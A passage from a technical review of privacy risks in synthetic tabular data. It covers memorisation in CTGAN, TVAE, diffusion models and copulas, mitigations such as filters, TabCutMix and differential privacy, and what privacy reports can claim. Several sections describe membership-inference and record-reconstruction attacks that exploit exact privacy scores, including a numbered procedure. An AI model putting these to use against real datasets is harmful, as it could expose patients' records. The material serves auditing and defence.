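| Source of the training data | Random-baseline score | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Real patients | – | 0.340 |
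| Vine copula | 0.31 | 0.343 |
| Gaussian mixture copula | 0.31 | 0.346 |
| Adversarial random forest | 0.30 | 0.348 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.28 | 0.358 |
| Independent columns | 0.34 | 0.395 |
| CTGAN | 0.59 | 0.550 |

CTGAN looks almost twice as private as any other generator in the table, but its synthetic records were far from the real ones because they were inaccurate. The synthetic women were five years too young on average, and 25% of them had diabetes, compared with 9% of the real patients.

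Faul and colleagues simulated two columns of data from a Gaussian mixture copula and fitted each generator to them. The mixture copula generator scored 0.08, although it was the correct type of model for these data. This was below the researchers' minimum for privacy of 0.1, a threshold they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. CTGAN, which fitted badly, passed with a score of 0.25. Faul and colleagues treat the low score as a possible privacy concern, but they didn't compare the distances with those of unseen data. A correct model's rows should be as close to the training data as new draws from the same source, so the low score is not evidence of copying here.

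They also propose a test that compares the smallest distance between two real patients, as a baseline, with the smallest distance between a real patient and a synthetic one. The test then shuffles the two sets of distances to see how often chance gives an equally large difference. The copulas passed. But if k patients have a synthetic row closer to them than any two real patients are to each other, the p-value is about 1/2ᵏ. The p-value falls below 0.05 only when there are at least five such patients, so the test can't rule out a few near copies.

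Ward and colleagues found that the generators with the best synthetic data, judged by classifier accuracy and similarity of distributions, were also the most exposed to attack on average. TabSyn and RealTabFormer usually ranked highest on both quality and exposure. The researchers describe this as a hidden privacy drawback of good data.

A generator that learns nothing from the training data cannot leak it, so poor generators will rank among the safest. A plain copy of the training table would get excellent quality scores and leak everything. These extremes can produce a link between quality and leakage, but they don't show that a generator has to memorise people to learn the population's patterns. MOSTLY AI's generator in Platzer and Reutterer's study combined high accuracy with a closer-to-training share near 50%. The study included no attacks, so it shows only that a generator can produce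 good data without widespread copying of whole rows.

Poor synthetic data isn't necessarily safe either. CTGAN has the lowest attack score in the first table above, yet its synthetic tables usually exposed the person from the Netherlands. The fairest comparison is between generators of similar quality. On the 359 patients, the vine copula, the mixture copula and the random forest predicted risk about equally well and had nearly the same distance scores, so there is no reason to prefer one of them on either measure.

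### Training length

The same generator and dataset can give very different results in different studies. TabSyn's developers reported that 63.2% of TabDDPM's rows for the online shoppers data were closer to the training records than to the holdout. Fang and colleagues got 51.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points over five runs. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points, so the two groups probably trained the model or prepared the data differently.

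Fang and colleagues found that the memorisation ratio for both TabSyn and TabDDPM generally rose with the number of training epochs and then levelled off. TabSyn's ratio settled after about 500 epochs on the Adult and credit-default datasets, while TabDDPM's kept fluctuating for up to 4,000. TabSyn's final ratio was about 20% on the credit-default data and 80% on Magic, a dataset of telescope signals.

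Either copying or ordinary learning could explain why the share of generated rows counted as memorised rises with longer training. Early in training, a generator's rows are far from every real record, so each row's two nearest real records are about equally distant and few rows count as memorised. As the rows become more realistic, the share should rise towards its value for holdout records, which are real records not used in training. Copying would push it above that value. Fang and colleagues' main results don't include the value for holdout records, so their curves don't show whether or when copying began.

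The share of synthetic rows closer to the training table than to the holdout table is a partial check on the memorisation ratio. If every row counted as memorised were a copy of a training row, and the other rows were equally likely to be closer to either table, the share would be 50% plus half the memorisation ratio. This assumes the two tables are the same size, which the reported shares suggest.

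| Dataset and generator | Memorisation ratio | Share if all of these rows were copies | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default, TabDDPM | 19.3% | 59.7% | 49.1% |
| Credit default, TabSyn | 20.1% | 60.1% | 51.1% |
| Adult, TabDDPM | 31.0% | 65.5% | 51.6% |
| Adult, TabSyn | 29.3% | 64.6% | 50.4% |
| Online shoppers, TabDDPM | 31.4% | 65.7% | 51.4% |
| Online shoppers, TabSyn | 27.7% | 63.8% | 52.5% |

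The reported shares are far too low for most of these rows to be copies. Even the highest, 52.5%, would mean that about 5% of rows were copied. The two generators have similar memorisation ratios on each dataset, which suggests that the ratio depends mainly on the data.

One of Fang and colleagues' examples from Adult shows how a row can count as memorised without being a close copy. The real man is 67, works 40 hours a week and had a capital gain of $20,051. The synthetic man is 50, works 60 hours and had a gain of $15,024. The NNDR is 0.17, well below the cut-off of one third. The two men match in every categorical column, including a doctorate, self-employment and a job in sales. These columns dominate the distance measure Fang and colleagues used. If no other training record has this combination, any new person who has it will be much closer to the 67-year-old than to anyone else.

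Magic's 80% is harder to explain this way, because all its columns except the class label are numerical. If the records were evenly spread, at most about 33% of rows would fall below the cut-off by chance. The excess is a reason to suspect copying, but real telescope data may not be evenly spread. An auditor could get a baseline for the real data by calculating the ratio for held-out signals. Fang and colleagues show that cut-offs of a half and a quarter give results that correlate closely with those for a third, but changing the cut-off doesn't supply that baseline.

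For CTGAN and TVAE, the studies by Ward, Zuo and Faul and their colleagues all used a fixed training length, so they don't show how the risk grows with more epochs. Comparing epoch counts between studies doesn't help much, because an epoch includes more network updates when the table is larger. With CTGAN's usual batch of 500 rows, the 300 epochs that Zuo and colleagues ran on about 39,000 Adult records took 23,400 updates, while Faul and colleagues' 500 epochs on 359 patients took only 500. This short training may be why CTGAN fitted the patient data so badly, and it may explain the high distance score more than any general property of CTGAN does.

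### Number of training records

Fang and colleagues also trained TabSyn on random samples of each dataset, from half of the records down to 0.1%. The smallest samples gave the highest memorisation ratios on all four datasets. For Magic, the increase became prominent only at 0.1%.

A 0.1% sample contains fewer than 50 records for Adult and about a dozen for the online shoppers dataset, so these results describe an extreme case. Small samples also raise the chance level of the ratio when a table has many categories, because fewer records share any given combination. For evenly spread numerical data, the chance level doesn't depend on the number of records, so the increase on Magic is better evidence of copying.

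Ward and colleagues found a correlation of −0.239 between the number of training records and the AUC of the best attack. Smaller tables tended to leak more, but size accounted for only about 6% of the variation in AUC. The reported p-value of about 10⁻²⁴ is valid only if the synthetic tables are independent, and they come from only 48 datasets. With 48 independent observations, a correlation of this size would have a p-value of about 0.10. Averaging the results within each dataset before computing the correlation would remove some noise and might reveal a stronger relationship.

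This method would produce a negative correlation between training size and attack success even if nobody's data leaked. The best of ten independent useless attacks scores about 0.55 on average with 100 holdout records, but only 0.52 with 1,000 training and 1,000 holdout records. Part of the apparent effect of training size therefore comes from the number of people the attacks were tested on.

Cheng and Bahmani made a more direct comparison by shrinking a single dataset, the credit-default data. Their attack on TabDDPM then identified 94% of members, up from 6%. They did this with only one generator, but the effect is much too large to be noise.

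This affects how to split records between the holdout and the training table. If a hospital audits a generator fitted to half its patients and then refits it to all of them, the second model will usually leak less about each person, provided the other settings stay the same. The audit of the first model is therefore more likely to overstate the second model's risk than to understate it. It can still miss the risk to some patients, since one with a unique diagnosis may have been in the half left out of the first model's training data.

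### Model capacity

Ward and colleagues note that the newer, larger models in their benchmark leaked the most. But TabSyn and RealTabFormer differ from CTGAN in their whole design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. Isolating it would require training the same generator with wider or narrower layers while keeping everything else fixed, which neither Ward and colleagues nor Zuo and colleagues did.

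The mixture copula is the simplest example of why a generator's capacity should affect the risk of memorisation. With seven columns, each component needs seven averages and 28 variances and covariances, or 35 numbers. Faul and colleagues used three components, so their model has about 107 numbers to describe 359 patients, and each component covers 120 patients on average. With 50 components, the model would have about 1,800 numbers and each component would cover about seven patients, so its peaks could follow small groups or even single patients. Researchers could find out when this begins by gradually adding components and comparing the probability the model gives to training records with the probability it gives to holdout records.

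The number of weights in a neural network is only a rough guide to how much training data it memorises. Most networks could store a small table many times over, but how much they store depends on the loss function and how long they train. Tests should therefore vary network size and training length together, since a large network that stops training early may copy less than a small one that trains for much longer.

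### Sampling, batches and packing in CTGAN

The CTGAN setting that seems most likely to cause memorisation is how it samples categories during training, because it uses the record of a person with a unique category as the real example far more often than anyone else's.

Zuo and colleagues sampled categories at their real frequencies instead and measured what this did to the usefulness of the data. The figures are the accuracy of a classifier that learned from the synthetic rows:

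| Version of CTGAN | Adult | Bank customers | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.718 | 0.648 | 0.923 |
| Categories sampled at real frequencies | 0.729 | 0.601 | 0.919 |
| Real rows drawn without regard to category | 0.728 | 0.589 | 0.904 |
| No penalty on the critic's slope | 0.547 | 0.559 | 0.916 |

The researchers conclude that the sampling method has no substantial effect on usefulness, although accuracy on the bank customers fell by about five points. They didn't measure privacy in this experiment. The change should still make CTGAN copy people with rare categories less, because it would train on them no more often than on anyone else. It wouldn't stop CTGAN from producing a unique category, because the category would keep its slot.

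Batch size is difficult to test alone. On 39,000 records, raising the batch from 500 rows to 5,000 cuts the number of updates in 300 epochs from 23,400 to 2,100. The networks still use each record about as often, but have far fewer updates in which to fit it. If the auditor instead keeps the number of updates constant, the networks use each record ten times as often. A comparison of batch sizes should therefore report both the number of updates and how often the networks use each record, or readers may mistake an effect of training length for an effect of the batch.

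Packing discourages CTGAN from generating the same patient repeatedly, so reducing the pack from ten rows to one should mainly affect how copies are spread across training records. The closer-to-training share might not show this change, so an auditor who varies packing should also count how many different training records have copies.

None of the experiments by Ward, Zuo or Faul and their colleagues varied batch size or packing, so these effects are still predictions based on how CTGAN works.

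### Loss weight and latent size in TVAE

The loss weight in TVAE determines how much a private region of codes must improve a record's reconstruction to outweigh the penalty. At a weight of 1, a region that takes up one ten-thousandth of the prior's probability must improve the record's log-probability by more than 9.2. This threshold falls to 4.6 at SDV's default weight of 2, and to 1.8 at a weight of 5.

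A private region for the patient with a fairly typical profile would improve the log-probability by only 5, which is too little at a weight of 1 but enough at the default weight. Doubling the weight can therefore extend copying from unusual patients to fairly ordinary ones, if the networks are flexible enough and train long enough to separate them.

The number of latent dimensions should matter less. The penalty depends on how much of the prior's probability a region takes up, and a region can take up one ten-thousandth in either two dimensions or 128. Dimensions that the encoder doesn't use add nothing to the penalty. With very few dimensions, though, it is harder for the decoder to keep thousands of regions apart, because neighbouring regions are packed together and the output has to change abruptly at each boundary.

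These predictions would be easy to check by training TVAE with loss weights of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 on the same split. Zuo and colleagues used only one TVAE configuration per dataset, so we can't tell from their results whether the loss weight caused its low distance scores.

### Marginals in copulas

Faul and colleagues compared several copulas but didn't vary the marginals separately. SDV's default Gaussian copula differed from their mixture copula in both its marginals and its dependence structure. It also fitted some columns poorly. The standard deviation of total cholesterol was 0.28 in its output and 0.98 among the real patients, and the spread of blood pressure was about half that in the real data. A narrower spread brings rows closer to typical patients, which may be why this copula had the lowest distance score even though it didn't fit the data best.

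Three of the generators estimated the marginals in the same way, so comparing them isolates the effect of the dependence structure. On a breast cancer dataset with four closely related measurements, the distance score was 0.27 when the columns were independent, 0.14 with the vine copula and 0.13 with the mixture copula. Adding the real correlations roughly halved the score. Unseen patients have those correlations too, so a publisher who returned to independent columns to raise the score would lose useful information without necessarily protecting anyone.

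The choice of marginal matters more for single values. An auditor can test this by keeping the correlation matrix fixed and switching the marginal between a beta distribution, a kernel density estimate and the empirical distribution. For each one, the auditor counts the exact values in the synthetic table, such as a salary to the cent, that occur in only one training record. This count may go from almost none to thousands while the distance to closest record (DCR) over all columns hardly changes.

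### Number of rows released

Ward and colleagues produced synthetic tables one, two and three times as large as the training table for each generator and dataset. Table size had a statistically significant but small effect on the best attack's AUC (η² = 0.058, or roughly 6% of the variation). This makes sense for attacks that estimate how densely synthetic rows surround a person's record, because further rows add little once the table is large enough for a good estimate.

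Suppose one patient in a dataset of 10,000 has a unique diagnosis and the generator reproduces it at its real frequency. The chance that the diagnosis appears at least once is about 10% in a release of 1,000 rows, 63% in 10,000 and 95% in 30,000. This would barely affect Ward and colleagues' averages over many people, but for that patient the number of rows is one of the most important settings. Limiting the release protects the patient only if the generator stays private, because anyone who has the fitted generator can produce as many rows as they like.

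### What to vary first

For neural generators, training length is the best setting to test first, because a single run can supply many results. The auditor saves the generator at regular intervals, produces a table from each saved version, and compares data quality with the closer-to-training share. If quality has stopped improving while the share is still rising, the extra training is probably adding copies. The auditor also needs to repeat the run with several random seeds, because two runs with the same settings may differ as much as two runs with different settings.

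The auditor should next vary the settings that affect a known weakness of the generator. For CTGAN this is the sampling of categories, especially if the table has values that only a few people share, and for TVAE it is the loss weight. A copula has no training length to vary, so the auditor should begin with the marginals and the treatment of rare categories. The closer-to-training share is not enough to test these settings, so the auditor should also search for rare values or plant canaries with unique categories.

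The auditor can test capacity, batch size and packing later, partly because their effects are hard to separate from those of training length. The number of rows can also be tested later if the table has no rare values, but otherwise it is worth testing early. Whatever the order, the auditor needs to reserve a second group of holdout records for the final audit and not use it until the settings are final.

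## What to do when synthetic records are too close

Synthetic rows close to real records need a response only if the generator produces more of them near training records than near holdout records. In that case, the hospital can edit the synthetic rows, change the training data or procedure, or retrain with differential privacy.

### Deleting or repairing the rows

The quickest response is a similarity filter, which deletes every synthetic row that matches a training record or comes within a set distance of one. Three of the twelve companies that Ganev and De Cristofaro tracked offered such a filter. It removes the visible copies, but the gaps it leaves in the synthetic data can reveal the training records it was meant to protect.

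Deleting synthetic rows that exactly match training records can reveal information that the rows themselves would not. Suppose a generator produces a certain profile once in every 1,000 rows, whether or not anybody in the training table has it. A release of 10,000 rows should contain about ten rows with that profile, and the chance of it containing none is about 1 in 22,000. If the profile is missing, an outsider who knows that the hospital deletes exact matches can conclude that somebody in the training table has it.

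Ganev and De Cristofaro demonstrated this with their two-dimensional normal data. They drew 100,000 synthetic tables from the true distribution without fitting a generator, so the unfiltered points contained no information about the training records. They then applied the filter and kept the tables that passed all three privacy tests. When they plotted the remaining points together, there were holes around the training records, a pattern they call "Swiss cheese". The holes in sparse regions revealed all 108 outliers.

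The attack gets much harder as columns are added. In 12 hours, it located 84% of the outliers with three columns, 1% with four and almost none with five, because the number of regions to search rose from 442 with two columns to nearly 9 million with five. A filter on a 15-column table is therefore unlikely to expose every unusual patient to someone searching at random. Checking for one suspected person is easier, because an attacker who can ask the generator for rows with chosen values can search around that person's values one column at a time. This took seconds even with more than 100 columns. Both versions of the attack need far more rows than a single release usually contains.

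Filtering also makes the data less useful. A table without any matches is unrealistic by the standard of Platzer and Reutterer's holdout comparison, because even some real people outside the training data match a training record. The filter deletes common profiles first, so a hospital could lose most of its synthetic records of women in their eighties who use a walking aid. It would still keep a row that reveals a patient's unique diagnosis but otherwise looks nothing like that patient's record.

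The filter also makes later audits harder to interpret. It removes synthetic rows near training records but not those near holdout records, which lowers the closer-to-training share. That share can then look normal even if the generator leaks in other ways.

*PEG-Tab* (Li, Liu and Khalil, 2026) tries to repair risky rows before discarding them. The software scores each new row for copying, rare values and closeness to training records, and finds the columns that contribute most to the score. The generator then produces two alternatives with those columns changed. The software picks one of the three versions, favouring low scores, and releases it only if its score is below a threshold. After three failed rounds, it releases nothing. The method needs the training table and access to the generator's internal workings, but no retraining.

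The repairs cut the average share of near copies from 7.8% to 2.7% across five datasets and four generators, including CTGAN, TVAE and TabDDPM. A filter that chose from three times as many rows cut the share to 5.1%. In a separate experiment on four of the datasets, the repaired tables were more useful than the filtered ones for training predictive models in 12 of 16 combinations of generator and dataset.

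The repairs did not make membership inference reliably harder. Li and colleagues designed their score without using one shadow-model attack, which they kept as an independent check. The attack's AUC rose by 0.003, a change consistent with chance. With only eight shadow models, the attack may have missed a small improvement, but the result is a reason not to treat fewer near copies as proof of less leakage. The release threshold also acts as a filter, so many repaired tables from the same generator could develop gaps around training records.

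### Exact scores on request

Some commercial platforms let customers generate as many tables as they like and see a privacy score for each one. The platform computes the score using the training records, so each score can reveal something about those records.

Suppose three of 1,000 synthetic rows match a training record, giving an identical match share of 0.300%. An attacker adds one patient's record to the synthetic table and asks for the share again. If the patient is in the training data, the share rises to 4/1,001, or 0.400%. If she is not, it falls slightly to 3/1,001. The attacker can therefore learn with certainty from two queries whether she is in the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro's procedure checks only whether the share changed, which works if no row matched beforehand. Otherwise the attacker has to check whether it rose or fell.

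On an outlier from a six-column version of Adult, this attack had an AUC of 1.00 against all five generators tested and took less than a second. Three established attacks on the same record had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.95, and some took more than 100 hours. An attacker who knows everything about a patient except her diagnosis can use the same method to find it, by submitting one version of her record for each possible diagnosis and seeing which one matches.

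Rounding the scores offers little protection, because the attacker can submit 1,000 copies of the record instead of one. If the record belongs to a member, the match share rises to about 50%. If the platform then withholds the score because the table failed the test, the attacker can still infer membership from the failure.

An attacker can work out a single row's distance from an average. Suppose the attacker knows that a common row differs from its nearest training record in two columns, and submits 100 copies of it together with one new row. If the mean distance is 2.02, the 101 distances add up to about 204, so the new row must differ from its nearest record in four columns. If the mean is 1.98, the total is about 200, so the new row is an exact match.

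Ganev and De Cristofaro used this kind of feedback to reconstruct whole records that the attacker did not know in advance:

1. The attacker generates a large synthetic sample, sorts it into clusters and keeps the smallest, where unusual people are most likely to be.
2. The attacker generates many more tables and asks for the distance from each unusual row to its nearest training record. A distance of zero means that the row is a real record.
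3. If a row is only a few columns away from a real record, the attacker changes one column at a time. When the distance rises, the old value was right. When it doesn't, the attacker tries other values until the distance falls.

The attack recovered between 78% and 100% of the training outliers across all the generators and datasets. These are the results for CTGAN:

| Dataset | Outliers recovered by generating rows | After correcting columns |
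|---|---|---|
| Adult, 6 columns | 99% | Not needed |
| Adult, 14 columns | 0% | 80% |
| Census, 41 columns | 74% | 90% |
| Small images of digits, 65 columns | 0% | 80% |

On the 14-column Adult data, CTGAN had not produced any of the outliers, so the attacker could reconstruct them only by using the scores. The researchers also attacked a generator that filled every column independently and another that chose values at random. Neither could memorise whole records, but the attacker still recovered about 79% of the training data from the six-column Adult table. That table allows only about 100,000 different rows, so random guesses often hit a real record, and the attacker could use the scores to identify the correct guesses.

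The attack requires a lot of access. The attacker must be able to draw thousands of tables from one fitted generator, edit them before submitting them, and get exact scores for every table that passes. But the attacker does not need real data or knowledge of how the generator works. Ganev and De Cristofaro argue that commercial platforms offered this access.

A hospital that publishes only one table gives an attacker less information. When the researchers allowed one table and one set of scores, the attack recovered 8–17% of the outliers in the six-column Adult data, and at most 32% of its guesses were right. It recovered none from the other datasets. If the hospital publishes no scores, the attacker has no feedback and must rely on ordinary membership inference attacks. An auditor can therefore compute distances internally without enabling this attack, but should not offer exact scores as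 a service. Reporting only pass or fail reduces the leakage, though Ganev and De Cristofaro think a patient attacker could still find approximate matches.

### Changing the training data or procedure

Retraining can address the cause of copying. The simplest change is to stop training earlier, since the memorisation ratio of diffusion models tends to rise with training before it levels off. However, stopping before the generator has finished learning the general patterns makes it less accurate.

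Stopping training early may give the least protection to the people at greatest risk. Fang and colleagues tracked individual records while TabDDPM trained, and found that it tended to start copying the 5% of records it copied most often earlier than the rest. The generator also repeatedly stopped and resumed copying these records. Which records it copies therefore depends partly on when training ends, so an auditor should check several stopping points.

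The hospital can group rare categories before training. If it merges every diagnosis with fewer than, say, 20 patients into "other", CTGAN cannot output a diagnosis that only one patient has. Capping extreme values similarly hides the longest hospital stay. Analysts can no longer study the merged diagnoses, however, and a rare combination of common values can still identify someone. The hospital should choose the groups so that "other" contains more than one patient, because a group of one offers no protection.

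#### Mixing and removing records

TabCutMix, which Fang and colleagues designed for diffusion models, creates new training rows by combining the records of two people from the same class, such as two patients who fell. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1, then takes each column from the first record with probability λ and from the second otherwise. This mixing gives the generator fewer chances to learn which values belong together in one person's record.

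Some of the mixed rows are still real records. With 14 columns, the chance that every value comes from the same person is 2/15, or about 13%. Other rows may be impossible, such as a man with a pregnancy-related diagnosis. A later version, TabCutMixPlus, groups strongly correlated columns and swaps each group as a unit, which preserves more of the relationships between columns.

DynamicCut removes training records instead. It trains the generator once, ranks the records by how strongly the generator copies them early in training, deletes the top 10% and retrains. DynamicCutMix adds TabCutMix to the second run. The table shows the memorisation ratio for three generators and, in the last column, β-recall before and after DynamicCutMix. β-recall measures how much of the real data's variety the synthetic rows cover.

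| Generator and dataset | Original ratio | TabCutMix | DynamicCutMix | β-recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabDDPM, Adult | 31.0% | 27.6% | 26.3% | 51.5 → 45.8 |
| CTGAN, Adult | 21.7% | 19.8% | 16.5% | 26.3 → 23.3 |
| TVAE, Adult | 30.8% | 29.4% | 26.1% | 29.9 → 31.5 |
| TabDDPM, online shoppers | 31.4% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 52.6 → 46.2 |
| TabDDPM, credit default | 19.3% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 44.4 → 37.9 |
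| CTGAN, credit default | 12.8% | 12.9% | 12.5% | 16.5 → 16.6 |
| TVAE, credit default | 17.2% | 16.4% | 16.3% | 20.6 → 21.7 |

Classifiers trained on the synthetic data performed about as well as before, and sometimes better. The main drawback was that the synthetic data became less varied, with β-recall falling by about six points for TabDDPM on every dataset. Removing the most-copied records probably contributes to this, since some of them belong to unusual people. Those people are better protected because the final generator never trains on their records, but the records nearest theirs may then become the isolated ones.

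On Adult, DynamicCut without mixing worked about as well as deleting a random 10% of the records. It lowered TabDDPM's ratio to 26.8%, whereas Fang and colleagues reached 19.4% by deleting the records the finished generator copied most. The result also depends on how many early epochs the ranking uses. On the credit-default data, DynamicCutMix reduced the ratio by 18% when the ranking used the first 600 epochs, but by only 6% when it used the first 700.

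Fang and colleagues evaluated these methods by memorisation ratio, data quality and the closer-to-training share, but did not test whether the methods made attacks less successful. For TabDDPM on Adult, the share was already close to chance, so DynamicCutMix lowered it only from 51.6% to 50.8%.

A lower memorisation ratio can hide a leak. Suppose a synthetic row takes seven values from one patient and seven from another, and the two patients differ in all 14 columns. The row is equally far from both, so its NNDR is 1 and it does not count as memorised. It may still contain the first patient's unique diagnosis and six other true facts about her. A hospital that adopts any of these methods should run the same membership attacks before and after, including attacks on its most unusual patients.

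### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits one record's influence on every possible output, so it covers even leaks that nobody has thought to test for. The guarantee also applies to anything computed from the output without using the real data again. A publisher can therefore draw a thousand tables from a differentially private generator, or delete rows that break logical rules, without weakening the guarantee.

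Comparing those tables with the training records does weaken the differential privacy guarantee. In the match-share example, the score is 0.400% if and only if the patient is in the training data, which no finite ε allows. Ganev and De Cristofaro trained four generators with differential privacy at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1 and gave the attacker exact scores. The attacker still recovered more than 95% of the outliers in the six-column Adult data. Similarity filters break the guarantee for the same reason. After the researchers reported their findings to two companies, one stopped offering filters alongside differentially private training.

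A publisher could add noise to the scores too. But each noisy score uses up part of the privacy budget, the total ε the publisher is willing to allow, so unlimited scoring would eventually exhaust any budget.

#### PATE-GAN under attack

PATE-GAN splits the training records among several "teacher" networks, each of which learns to tell real rows from synthetic ones. A "student" network learns from their combined votes with noise added, and the generator trains against the student. Each record affects only one teacher, so the noise can hide that record's influence.

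Ward and colleagues included PATE-GAN in their benchmark of 48 datasets. At ε = 1, the best attack had a mean AUC of 0.536, the lowest of the nine generators, although CTGAN without differential privacy was only slightly higher at 0.544. On the ten datasets where attacks worked best, the results were worse:

| ε | Mean AUC | Members identified without a false positive | Highest AUC that ε allows |
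|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.628 | 19.0% | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.670 | 24.8% | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.668 | 25.4% | 0.99995 |

The last column is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), the limit under strict differential privacy. The measured AUCs are all below this limit, but at ε = 5 or 10 the guarantee would permit an almost perfect attack.

The 19% at ε = 1 is harder to reconcile with the guarantee, under which an attack that identifies 19% of members must, in the long run, wrongly flag at least 7% of non-members. At that rate, an attack would flag none of 100 non-members less than once in 1,000 tries. Such luck is more likely here because the result comes from the ten worst datasets and the best of ten attacks, and because some datasets had fewer non-members. A software fault could also explain it. The benchmark results don't show which explanation is right, but they are a good reason to inspect the implementation or test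 it with canaries. Ward and colleagues still recommend differential privacy because, when correctly implemented, it also protects against attacks not yet invented.

#### Why distances may not follow ε

Zuo and colleagues built differentially private versions of CTGAN and TVAE. Besides adding noise to training, they had to fix privacy leaks in data preparation. For example, standard CTGAN fits its modes to the real values, so they replaced the modes with equal-width bins between limits they assume are public. The table shows SDMetrics' overfitting score, where higher is supposed to be safer, and the accuracy of classifiers trained on the synthetic data, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

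| ε | Private CTGAN's score, Adult | Private CTGAN's score, German credit | Accuracy with private CTGAN, Adult | Accuracy with private TVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.893 | 0.615 | 0.681 | 0.508 |
| 5 | 0.901 | 0.733 | 0.709 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.842 | 0.762 | 0.734 | 0.500 |
| No noise | 0.875 | 0.908 | 0.784 | 0.753 |

Strengthening the privacy guarantee (lowering ε) made CTGAN's data steadily less useful but did not consistently improve the overfitting score. The score barely changed on Adult, and on the German credit data it was worst under the strongest guarantee. Zuo and colleagues found no apparent relation between ε and the score across their six datasets.

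Adding noise need not move the distance score in a consistent direction. The noise is set for the worst case, whereas the score describes the typical synthetic row, so if the generator copied few whole rows without noise, the average barely changes. Noise also damages the generator in ways that can raise or lower distances. Some synthetic rows end up far from every real person, while others cluster around a few common profiles and so are close to many real people. With noise, TVAE produced hardly any of the high earners who make up 24% of the Adult dataset. The German credit scores are also imprecise because that dataset is small.

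A distance score can't confirm or disprove a differential privacy guarantee, but an auditor can still use it to catch a gross mistake, such as publishing the training table by accident.

#### Publishing noisy counts

*CoRTeC* avoids training a generator on real rows. It divides people into groups by a fixed rule, such as education and weekly working hours, and counts how often each value and outcome occurs in each group. It adds random noise to every count before publishing it. In one release based on the Adult dataset, the published number of graduates working 40 hours a week was 762, which includes noise with a typical size of 25. A statistical model or a language model then generates rows to match the published counts, without access to any real record.

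The method uses the whole privacy budget on the counts, so the hospital can review every number before release, and anyone can produce more tables from the counts without further privacy loss. At ε = 2, classifiers trained on the synthetic Adult rows came within 0.02 AUC of classifiers trained on a real sample of the same size. The synthetic rows reproduced relationships between pairs of columns less accurately, because the method fixes in advance which statistics to measure.

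The strongest membership attack in the paper performed far below the theoretical limit, but that limit is loose. At ε = 2, it allows an attack to identify 88% of members while wrongly flagging 12% of non-members.

The guarantee also depends on what the hospital treats as public. *CoRTeC* assumes that the list of possible values in each column is public, but some of the paper's runs took category lists from the real data. If a hospital did the same, the list would include any diagnosis that only one patient has, and no amount of noise in the counts would hide it. Using an official list of diagnosis codes would avoid this. The stated ε also applies to a single row. If a patient can have up to five hospital stays in the table, ε = 2 per row becomes ε = 10 per patient, so the hospital should limit the number of stays per patient or add more noise.

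## What a privacy report can claim

After the audit, the hospital has to tell patients, data protection officers and future users what it found. Publishers often cite distance scores as grounds for calling a table anonymous. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, so people who receive an anonymous table have no GDPR duties to the patients.

### Vendors' claims

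Eleven of the twelve vendors that Ganev and De Cristofaro tracked claimed on their websites to comply with privacy laws such as the GDPR, although no established standard connects privacy metrics for synthetic data to those laws. Seven of the twelve offered differentially private training. The other five relied on similarity metrics or filters alone, and four of those five claimed compliance.

The researchers took their pass criteria from a vendor that considers a table "truly anonymous" if it passes the holdout comparisons for DCR, NNDR and identical matches. Their table with 108 slightly shifted outliers passed all three. Public bodies have made similar claims. According to Ganev and De Cristofaro, the European Commission used such metrics to assess synthetic records of cancer patients, and its Joint Research Centre called attacks on synthetic data "virtually impossible".

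Some vendors still make broad claims. MOSTLY AI's product guide describes its synthetic data in general as generated "in a privacy-safe way", although differential privacy, added in November 2024, is optional. Clearbox lists regulatory compliance among the advantages of synthetic data. The guide to riskutility is more careful, describing the package's metrics as measures of observed risk in particular datasets and recommending that ε be reported alongside them when the generator is differentially private. But the package still condenses more than a dozen measures into a single pass-or-fail result.

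MOSTLY AI also ran a test that doesn't use distances. It trained predictive models on real data with and without certain people, then on synthetic data made from each version. Including those people changed the accuracy of the models trained on real data, but not of those trained on synthetic data. The company concludes that synthetic data "prevents the privacy leak". Comparing results with and without a person is the right idea, but a model's overall accuracy would hardly change if the synthetic table exposed one patient's rare diagnosis.

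### What thirteen experts agreed on

Pilgram and colleagues ran a Delphi study between February and November 2024 to try to establish what a privacy report should contain. In a Delphi study, panellists rate statements anonymously, see how the group voted and then rate them again. Of the 20 experts in privacy metrics who were invited, 13 took part, and all of them completed the three rounds. The organisers stopped when the ratings no longer changed significantly, whether or not the panel agreed, to avoid forcing a consensus.

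The panel reached agreement on ten of the eleven statements and was collectively uncertain about the other. Consensus meant that the middle half of the ratings spanned no more than one point on a five-point scale, so up to three panellists could strongly disagree without preventing it. The panel included no patient representatives or members of ethics committees. Pilgram's slides describe a spin-off company that assesses the privacy of synthetic data, so the lab behind the study also has a commercial interest in the subject.

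The panel agreed that publishers should not use similarity metrics on their own to report privacy. A small distance can be a false alarm, because closeness to a training record matters only if somebody could identify the person behind it, and even then the synthetic row may get that person's diagnosis wrong. Distance metrics can also fail to detect a leak, as happened with the person from the Netherlands.

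The statement exempts distances used in a membership or attribute attack. A publisher could therefore report how well the nearest-distance attack identifies members, but not present a mean DCR as a privacy score. The Vector Institute's *Privacy Potions for Production* also rejects DCR as a standalone metric. In its experiments, attack success changed significantly with model size, batch size and the number of diffusion steps, while DCR stayed largely the same.

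The panel also recommended basing metrics on quasi-identifiers, the attributes an outsider is likely to know. Simulations by Pilgram and colleagues suggest that the worst case is an attack that uses only some of the columns. They took ten health datasets with 20 columns each and tried all 1,048,575 combinations of columns. The simulated adversary declared a person a member if a synthetic row matched on the chosen columns. Attacks using all 20 columns did far worse than the best attacks using fewer, because a single wrong value prevents a match. A distance tolerates a wrong value better than exact matching does, but the result is still a reason to test subsets of columns. Two panellists disagreed with the recommendation, partly because it is hard to judge what outsiders know. Acquaintances may know that somebody is obese, but even the patient may not recognise the term "interstitial nephropathy".

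For attribute disclosure, the panel endorsed comparing members with non-members. Models usually predict their training records slightly better than new ones, so a small gap between the two groups nearly always remains, and the publisher has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

### The threshold of 0.2

The panel remained uncertain about a proposed threshold for membership disclosure. It uses the F1 score, which combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of members the attack finds. Because F1 depends on how many of the targets are members, Pilgram and colleagues compare it with naive guessing:

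F_rel = (F1 − F_naive) / (1 − F_naive)

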